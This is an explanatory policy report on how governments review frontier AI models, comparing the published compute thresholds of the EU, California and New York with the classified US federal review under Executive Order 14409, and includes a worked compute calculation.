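# Published and confidential review criteria for frontier AI models, and their effect on compliance

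## The parts of a model review and the degrees of secrecy

A frontier model review is a government's examination of a powerful AI model, usually in the weeks before the developer releases it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, able to write, program and answer questions on almost anything, that is at or near the most capable level of its time. That level rises quickly, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may not count now. Governments have to decide which models to examine, how to test them and what to do about the results, and they can publish or withhold each of these decisions. The European Union and several US states publish the thresholds in their AI laws. The US federal government, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, classifies its threshold and has not released the accompanying framework.

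A company preparing to launch a model needs to know whether a government will review it, what tests the reviewers will use, and what will happen if the model performs poorly or shows dangerous abilities. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review. This demand is reasonable but harder to meet than it sounds, because a government can disclose some of this information and withhold the rest.

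### Five parts of a review

A review has a coverage threshold, a test, an outcome standard, a procedure and some way of reporting results.

The coverage threshold determines whether a model is subject to a review or a duty. Legislators have mostly set it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in several American texts, and a company can check its plans against them before training begins. De Mooy grants that compute is measurable and knowable in advance, but she calls it a screen rather than a definition of risk, since developers can make a model more capable after the main training run without adding much compute. The alternative is to set the threshold by capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit software flaws without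 help. This tracks the danger more closely, but nobody can be sure whether a model crosses the threshold until it has been tested, and by then the company has spent most of the money needed to develop it.

The test is what reviewers do to find out what the model can do. Much of it consists of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent one, DualChem, which Scale AI built with a US government partner. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts curated them and PhD-level evaluators checked them. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they answered about half the questions correctly, with the best at around 67 percent. It also found that models that recognized a question as potentially risky still answered it in most cases.

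Scale's partner was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a recent executive order that has agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, in areas such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for some time, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements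 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story run by the Mexican broadcaster N+, put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The outcome standard is the rule that determines what follows from a review, including which measurement counts and where the threshold lies. A score of 67 percent on DualChem, for example, does not by itself show whether there is cause for alarm. Accuracy may matter less than the model's willingness to answer risky questions, and neither may matter unless a novice with the model gets further than a novice with a search engine. De Mooy would have every review end in one of a closed set of determinations, each with a written rationale: proceed, proceed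 with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of bounded length while more evidence comes in, or restriction under an identified legal authority. A company that knows the test but not the outcome standard can measure its own model precisely and still not know whether it can launch.

Procedure covers deadlines, access and appeal, and three of De Mooy's five questions are about it, which seems the right emphasis. A thirty-day limit does little to help a company plan if it doesn't know when the thirty days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they run out (De Mooy wants release to be the default). Access covers who in government may handle the model and which outside organizations may use it before everyone else. A developer can hardly appeal a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so De Mooy asks for a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security.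 She also wants a different authority to hear the appeal.

The remaining part of a review is reporting the results to the company, legislators and the public. De Mooy thinks the public should get at least a yearly unclassified count of the models reviewed, with the length and outcome of each review. She accepts that officials should keep specific technical findings secret, but sees no reason to hide that a review happened. A government can change its reporting without changing the rest of a review. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The story that N+ carried in November still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. The pause does not seem total, since NIST's page on the center lists an assessment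 of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16.

### A familiar review: the driving test

The British driving test is a familiar review with all five parts. Its coverage is simple, since anyone who wants a full car licence has to take it. The outcome standard is public. The government's page *Driving test faults and your result* defines a pass as no more than 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous ones. The page also explains the procedure after a fail. The candidate must choose a new date at least 10 working days away, and may go to court with proof that the examiner did not follow the law, within six months in England and Wales or 21 days in Scotland. Winning does not change the result, but it may bring a refund or a free retest. At the end of the test, the examiner tells the candidate which faults he or she made. The guidance for examiners is also public,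 including details such as the total length of the test, which *Car driving test* gives as between 38 and 40 minutes.

Driving test candidates are not told the route in advance. Examiners use prepared routes, which they may change on the day, for instance to avoid road works, and candidates find out where they are going one junction at a time. Instructors set up their own routes for mock tests, as *Carry out mock driving tests for your pupils* advises. Few people think it unfair to withhold the route, because a learner who knows the marking scheme can prepare for any route. Someone who had practised only a known route could handle its roundabouts perfectly and still be dangerous on others.

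Benchmark builders do much the same when they hold out their questions, keeping them from the developers whose models will be tested. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they get better at the questions without improving as much at the subject. NIST runs a testbed on the same principle, with sequestered data. A reviewer can therefore publish the pass mark while keeping the test items secret, and the need to protect the items is no reason to hide the pass mark.

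The public part of the driving test is less exact than it looks, though. The limit of fifteen driving faults is clear, but a single serious fault is also enough to fail, and the page defines that as "something potentially dangerous". A driving fault that the candidate keeps making "could become a serious fault", but the page doesn't specify how many repeats that takes. A candidate who has read all of this can pull out in front of a van and still not know whether that was a minor fault or the end of the test. Long practice reduces this uncertainty, because instructors have watched many tests and know roughly where examiners draw the line. A new review of AI models has no such practice behind it, so vague words in its rules create more uncertainty than the same words would in a driving test.

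### Four degrees of openness

Each part of a review can be open to a different degree. The most open is a published criterion, meaning a threshold, test or standard that anyone can read before a government applies it. Its readers include the company under review, its rivals, its customers and any judge who later has to decide whether the reviewers followed their own rules.

A government can instead tell only the reviewed company. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) describes the federal framework in roughly this way, with details going to the companies in the process while those without an invitation to the August meetings "remain in the dark". For planning purposes, a company in the process may be as well off as under a published rule, but a smaller developer cannot tell whether its next model will cross the threshold. Critics therefore complain that Washington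 may be quietly deciding who gets a head start, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed who has access to the framework among the things outsiders did not know.

"Classified" is a narrower term than "secret". It means that officials have formally protected the information as a national security secret. Generally, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and passing it on can be a crime. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provides for a classified benchmarking process and lets agencies share the resulting assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company could have a few cleared employees who know where the threshold lies but may not explain it to the engineers whose work depends on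 it. The order neither classifies the framework as a whole nor requires anyone to publish it, and the White House has chosen not to publish it.

Finally, a criterion may have no fixed form. Officials may decide case by case, or write criteria that leave the decision open. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that neither of the last two terms is clearly defined. If that account is right, a leak of the full text would not help a developer much.

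It is tempting to line these up as four steps from open to shut, but the last belongs on a different scale. Who may read a criterion is one matter and whether it settles anything is another, and the two combine freely:

| | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Published | No more than 15 driving faults; 10²⁵ FLOP | A "potentially dangerous" fault |
| Withheld | The held-out questions of a benchmark | "State-of-the-art" capabilities, as Axios reports the federal framework |

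"Unpublished", "classified" and "vague" name different faults, and each would leave the company from the start of this section in a different position if it received the complete file tomorrow. If the criterion was merely unpublished, the company would have its answer, and the government could have given everyone the same answer by posting the document. If the criterion was classified, the company's cleared staff would have the answer, but officials would need to declassify the text or write an unclassified version before releasing it more widely, and they may have good reasons to refuse. If the criterion was vague, the company would still not have an answer, and publication would not help until someone in government decided what the criterion requires.

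A developer without access to classified criteria cannot tell whether a threshold is secret or has not been set, and would plan the same way in either case. President Trump's order of June 2 gave agencies 60 days to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". The think tank IAPS identified how the government would determine this as a consequential question that the order left unanswered, and on July 9 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still noted that the order itself did not define the term. There may have been no threshold to hide during those weeks. Since the August deadline there presumably is one, classified and perhaps quite exact.

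### What "compliance" can mean

People use "compliance" for at least three kinds of conduct, and accounts of how companies respond to a review often slide between them.

In the strictest sense, a company complies when it meets a legal duty imposed by statute and backed by a penalty. The EU and state laws create such duties. The executive order does not, because its text rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to a June analysis in Just Security, the administration would in any case have needed existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress to impose such a scheme lawfully.

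A company can also comply with a standard that the law doesn't require. In December 2026 the White House announced that signatories of its voluntary AI accord, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, would aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review "compliance with the Accord" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Each committee would compare its company's conduct with the text of the accord, which carries no legal penalty for falling short.

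Often "compliance" means only taking part. When De Mooy writes that AI labs are probably calculating that resisting the government would be worse for them than complying, she is talking about companies that hand over their models for review, whatever the reviewers then find. The Congressional Research Service is also referring to participation when it warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. There is disagreement about how free developers are to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", which amounts to claiming that developers now have to take part in practice, though not by law.

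A company might give the government its model and cooperate for the full thirty days, even though the model falls short of every standard the reviewers hold. Another might have the safest model in the industry and never take part in a review. If the outcome standard is secret and the reviewers do not report results, outsiders cannot tell these two companies apart by the quality of their models, and a count of "compliant" companies shows only how many took part.

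## What a developer can work out from published criteria

The EU, California and New York all set their coverage thresholds by training compute, so a company can find out in advance whether their duties will apply. The calculation needs only the size of the model and the amount of training text. The company can less easily predict what happens afterwards, because none of these laws sets a score that a model must reach before release. Developers must test their models, report on them and protect them, but they mostly decide for themselves which test result would be bad enough to hold a model back.

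### The thresholds as they stand

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, the upper one for models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly that harm from them could spread on a large scale. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in that tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can't establish this before building the model, so under the article a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, unless its developer shows otherwise.

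The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. With the notice, the developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models itself, including ones below the threshold, and must publish a list of the models in the upper tier.

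A developer in that tier must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art tools, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these requirements with fines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left the 10²⁵ figure unchanged.

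California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher, and adds a revenue threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every developer of a model above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report, and that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. These duties mostly concern catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

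New York's law ended up close to California's after revisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill was public and included numerical thresholds. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's definition of a covered model instead.

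The legislature also replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue threshold of $500 million in the preceding calendar year, the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, so a company cannot avoid it just by moving its engineers out of the state.

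Illinois has its own law, SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) surveys recent state laws and singles out Illinois for requiring safety audits, where other states have asked for transparency plans and incident reports. In an audit, an outsider examines the developer's work, and the developer can predict the result only if it knows the auditor's criteria.

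| | EU AI Act (upper tier) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue line for the fuller duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Applies from | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Penalties | Fines, since August 2, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

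### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a language model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It intends to train the model on 15 trillion tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an approximation for models of this type:

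C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is a count of operations. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the training procedure needs about four more to work out how to correct it. For this model:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

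This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the one in California and New York. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent, which here gives a range from about 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵. The whole range is above the EU threshold and below the American one. The company would have to cut its training text to about 4 trillion tokens to get under the EU threshold, or increase it to nearly 42 trillion to reach the American one.

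The formula fits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the company should then count only those. It can also calculate compute from the hardware alone, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In one example, the Commission assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, training the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 20 million chip-hours, or 84 days on 10,000 chips, which a company would have to plan in advance.

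The run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 23 days, but the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, reasoning that they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is over the threshold, the company has two weeks to send the Commission the figure, to two significant digits, and explain how it calculated it. Otherwise, the company must keep tracking its total compute during training and for as long as the model is in use.

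So the company knows before training starts that this model will bring the full set of upper-tier duties in Europe, and none under the frontier laws of California or New York, whatever the company's revenue. If its next model has a trillion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens, training will take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and all three laws will apply. The company would then have to produce a transparency report under California's law, and could check from last year's revenue whether it counts as a large developer. It could not do a similar calculation for the US federal review, because that threshold is classified.

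### Where the arithmetic stops helping

In its guidelines, the European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but defends it as the most suitable approach for now because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The proxy also becomes less accurate over time, because the same 10²⁵ FLOP produces a better model as researchers find more efficient methods. De Mooy describes this as erosion of the threshold.

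Low-compute training after the main run is a larger gap. The EU counts it, but it barely changes the total. For example, a company could stop its main run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and use another 5 × 10²³ on hacking exercises. The model might become much better at hacking and still be under the 10²⁵ threshold. The rules are looser still when a different company does the extra training. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold for a model trained from scratch.

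The guidelines also let developers leave out compute used for testing, for failed experiments, and for training the "parent" in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The last exclusion could matter a good deal. For example, a developer might use 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a parent with a trillion parameters, then have it write a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and the Commission counts this compute, even for text the developer discards. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, including the parent's text, takes another 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the threshold, although it learned from a model that took about twenty times as much compute.

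A developer can also plan a run to stay below a compute threshold. De Mooy says that compute can be "structured" under a threshold, a word that banks use for customers who split up their deposits to avoid a reporting limit. She is describing what the rule allows, not a recorded case, and how tempting it is must depend on how far the run would exceed the threshold. The company in the worked example would have to cut almost three quarters of its training text to escape the EU's upper tier, and would probably get a noticeably worse product. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could avoid the New York and California laws by cutting its compute by 5 percent, and its customers would hardly notice. Any avoidance of compute thresholds should therefore show up in runs just below them, especially among developers whose staff would find the paperwork a real burden.

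A company can deliberately stop just short of a threshold only if it knows where the threshold is, which is a fair but limited argument for secrecy. Secrecy would not address distillation or later training that uses little compute, both of which weaken any compute threshold, public or not. A regulator can also publish the threshold and keep the power to regulate models below it.

None of these gaps creates much uncertainty for the developer. A distilled model that escapes the upper tier may be bad for the public, but its developer could see in advance that it would escape. The exception is a training run close to the threshold. With a 30 percent margin, a developer whose estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP cannot be sure whether the true figure is above the threshold. Notifying is then the sensible course, since the Commission may fine a developer that crosses the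 threshold and does not notify, and the duties apply from the day the model crossed it.

The EU's powers to close such gaps do reduce certainty, and the strongest of them is designation. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the Commission to weigh seven criteria, including the model's size, data, benchmark results, autonomy and available tools. Only one criterion has a numerical threshold. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Commission presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. The annex doesn't give weights for combining the criteria.

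A developer with a model of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 12,000 European business customers can count both the operations and the customers. It still cannot work out whether the Commission will designate the model, because reach is one of seven criteria and officials decide how much it matters. This published criterion leaves the decision to judgment, like the "potentially dangerous" fault in the driving test. The developer does know that its duties would begin when the Commission informed it of a designation. Article 52 would let it ask for a reassessment after six months, provided that it had new, detailed and objective reasons.

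Developers above the threshold face a similar uncertainty if they contest their model's classification. Their main argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, and a company with a model of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP might well think so when others train far larger ones. It can submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. However, the Commission does not treat the "most advanced" level as fixed, so the level shifts as competitors release new models. The Commission also gives no credit for safeguards, because it regards a model with good protections as a risky model whose risks need managing. The developer must carry out its duties as usual while officials consider the case.

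The procedure for these disputes is better than the standard. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision, hears its reply and gives it access to the file. The final decision includes reasons. This covers much of what De Mooy wants from the American review. But the guidelines that describe this procedure do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

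The thresholds can change. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend them when necessary to keep up with the technology. In New York, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will have the authority to make rules under the RAISE Act (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A developer can be confident about the threshold for a training run that starts next month and rather less confident about one that starts in two years, but it will be able to read the new threshold when it is published.

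### What companies publish about their own models

Because these laws set no pass mark, the only way to find out what would make a developer delay a model is to read the developer's own documents. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Davis Polk, these frameworks explain the developer's approach to setting its thresholds for catastrophic risk. In effect, the states let the companies set the outcome standard themselves, provided they write about it publicly.

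The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what a Californian framework must contain. Each year, the developer must describe how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, who inside the company is responsible, how it protects its models from attack, and how its practices compare with national and international standards. It must also assess the risk from models that it uses only internally. This is useful because a compute threshold does not cover how a company uses a model before anyone outside has access to it.

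A developer publishes the transparency report later, when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, the report covers the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card, the technical description that companies already often publish with a model.

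If a company's framework sets a limit for some dangerous ability and its report gives the model's result, anyone can compare the two and check whether the company kept to its own rule. How well this works depends on how specific the rule is. A company might commit to holding back any model that completes a specified attack on a simulated network in more than one in ten attempts, or it might promise to take "appropriate measures" if a model shows "significant" offensive ability. Both promises would be published, but a customer or rival could check only the first. A company that expects outsiders to check its promises therefore has an obvious reason to make them vague.

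Redaction adds to the problem, because California lets developers black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These grounds are reasonable, since a full report could help someone carry out an attack, but they also cover the passages that matter most for predicting a decision. A developer could plausibly argue that the exact score at which its model's hacking ability becomes dangerous is cybersecurity information, and that its test for this ability is a trade secret. The public would then learn only that the company has a threshold and a test, which is about as much as it knows about the federal review.

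The EU relies less on public disclosure than California does. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts California's public reports with similar disclosures under the AI Act, which developers make directly to regulators. Developers must give the Commission's AI Office their technical documentation if it asks. The public gets only a summary of the training content and the list of upper-tier models, and the list is subject to protections for trade secrets and confidential business information. A European regulator can therefore check a company's claims against documents that a Californian reader might see only in part, if at all. The Californian documents, even when partly redacted, are more useful to a smaller developer hoping to learn from its rivals how much testing is enough.

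### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a published federal standard is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring describe four layers of commitments. A company is to run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It is also to have an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole arrangement.

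None of these commitments includes a number, whether a compute figure, a benchmark or a limit on what a model may do. The auditor assesses whether the controls are operating properly, so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. It is also unclear which companies the Accord covers. The text refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and Crowell & Moring observe that far more companies deploy models than train them. A business that builds its product on another company's model cannot tell whether it is expected to follow the Accord.

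On December 3 the administration met representatives of the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and added deadlines. CNA reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, which is also the deadline for the board committees to meet, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls.

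The dates are an improvement because an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But they are deadlines for setting up an organization, so a company can meet all of them whatever its auditor later finds. The minimum standards due in January are internal.

The companies have promised to meet regularly to establish standards, which might produce more exact criteria. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development. Congress could write the criteria instead. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the Accord's principles, but the Accord itself suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

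## The confidential US review under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 is public. It specifies who runs the federal review and roughly how the review proceeds, but not where the threshold lies or what happens to a model that crosses it. Section 3, which sets up the review, is fewer than 400 words long, and many press accounts omit four important words from it.

The order gives the work to three departments: the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The Department of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. Homeland Security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their systems. The departments also had to consult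 the president's science adviser, the director of NIST, and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing frontier models for the government.

### The benchmark and the threshold

The departments must build a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities", a term the order does not define. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) gives the example of finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale. The process covers only cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had mediocre hacking abilities would fall below the threshold.

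The same clause requires a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold is also classified. Hickok criticizes the order but grants that there is a reason to classify the benchmark, because secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

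The order then directs the NSA director to make "such a determination", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other War Department officials as appropriate. It is unclear which determination this means. The preceding sentence is about determining the threshold, so on a literal reading the director sets the threshold. Hickok takes the clause to mean that the director makes the final decision on whether a given model crosses it. The order later allows developers to ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, but does not name an official who must answer.

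The difference matters to a developer. If the director only sets the threshold, any agency with the benchmark can apply it and should reach the same answer. The score could be one consideration among several if the director decides on each model. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction in an Associated Press story run by PBS, but worried that it was vague about how the government, led by the NSA director, would choose models for scrutiny. The White House said at the time that the review would be selective. It wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because that would chill free speech and innovation.

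The order's closest provision to a promise of disclosure is its clause on sharing assessments "as appropriate." The clause covers test results but not the tests themselves or, on its face, the threshold, and "as appropriate" lets officials choose what to share and with whom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes covered when it completes 40 of 100 classified tasks, and that a company's model completes 42. If officials tell the company only that its model is covered, it cannot know whether the model barely met the threshold or far exceeded it. If they also share the score, the company can infer that the threshold is 42 or lower. It needs both numbers to judge whether a cheaper or slightly weaker version would also be covered.

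A company that submits many models could narrow the range of possible thresholds. If its next model scored 35 and was not covered, the threshold would have to be between 36 and 42. A smaller developer with one model would learn much less. The people who have to defend against these models would also learn little. Hickok expects that many cybersecurity professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will not know how the government rates the models.

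### From the first request to general release

The order also directs the departments to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers should be able to ask the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, give the government access to such a model for a limited time, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", the organizations that will receive the model early.

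Developers are not required to ask whether a model is covered, and the order sets no deadline for officials to answer. Officials would normally have to handle the model in some form to run the benchmark before answering. The access period comes afterwards because it applies to models that are already covered. The government may therefore have the model for more than thirty days in total.

Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mostly protect the developer, whose model would be very valuable to a thief, but they may not remove the risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built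 their models, what data they used and what their own adversarial testing found.

Early access for trusted partners is meant for defense. A model that finds software flaws can help a bank or a power company repair its systems before attackers get a similar tool. Under another section of the order, agencies help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government thus wants certain organizations to get covered models quickly, even though it worries about those models. The order does not specify who prevails if a developer and the government disagree about a partner.

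The government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service keeps this wording. Axios shortens it to 30 days before the models are "released", and in the page summary of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, developers share previews before models "are released to the public". A reader of either would naturally count back from the public launch instead of the release to partners.

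A company might plan to give its model to trusted partners on March 1, 2027 and to everyone on April 12. Under the order, government access could begin on January 30, 30 days before the partners get the model and 72 days before the public launch. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch instead, access would begin on March 13, 12 days after the partners received the model. A company that relied on the shortened version could be six weeks late in preparing its model for the government. The six weeks with partners are an assumption, because the order sets no length for that stage.

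The thirty-day period is a maximum, and the government might need only one week. The order has no rule for extending the period, and it does not say when the period starts for a company that skips the partners and releases its model directly to the public. The finished framework may settle these points or count the days differently, but the White House has not released it.

### A review without a pass mark

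The order gives developers little information about what happens after a model crosses the threshold. Within the review, the only stated effects of the designation are to make the model eligible for government access and early distribution to partners. The order sets no outcome standard. It does not specify a score at which officials may ask for a delay or a set of safeguards that would satisfy them, and it does not provide that the developer may go ahead when the thirty days are over.

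A developer who hands over a model for review has to consider how officials might use what they learn to act under other laws, and the order gives no criteria for that. The voluntary scheme itself arguably doesn't need published criteria, because the developer decides when to release the model whatever the reviewers think. The order's clause ruling out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits supports this view. However, that clause applies only to section 3, and the order's general provisions leave intact the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, according to the Center for American Progress.

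The developer would also have trouble holding officials to the order's terms. Like many executive orders, this one creates no right enforceable in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days or declined to share an assessment, the developer could not sue based on the order alone.

Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a more relaxed interpretation. The columnist thinks the government is not hiding much, because the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. On this view, the review mainly gives the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive ones that it would want to keep private anyway. This fits section 3 quite well, since the section is about access and partners and reads more like rules for a preview than for an exam. Officials may never have written an outcome standard,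 in which case there is none to publish. The column concedes that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models, and contrasts it with the public methods for approving drugs and testing cars.

### What is known of the finished framework

The order does not classify the voluntary framework, and according to Axios, policymakers and other observers had expected to see its details. On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline. The official did not describe its contents and said that its being unclassified did not mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone.

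Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had earlier sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. More companies attended a White House briefing on August 4. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people familiar with the process, and Nolan collected several of their accounts for Fortune. On October 30, in response to a disclosure lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, the office produced an index of the records it was withholding, which is another official source. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, based on a copy of the letter.

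These sources differ a good deal in how much weight they can bear:

| Subject | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Finished by the August 1 deadline | Official |
| Document | Seven pages, dated July 31, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | Official index |
| Models covered | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, both reportedly undefined | Unnamed sources |
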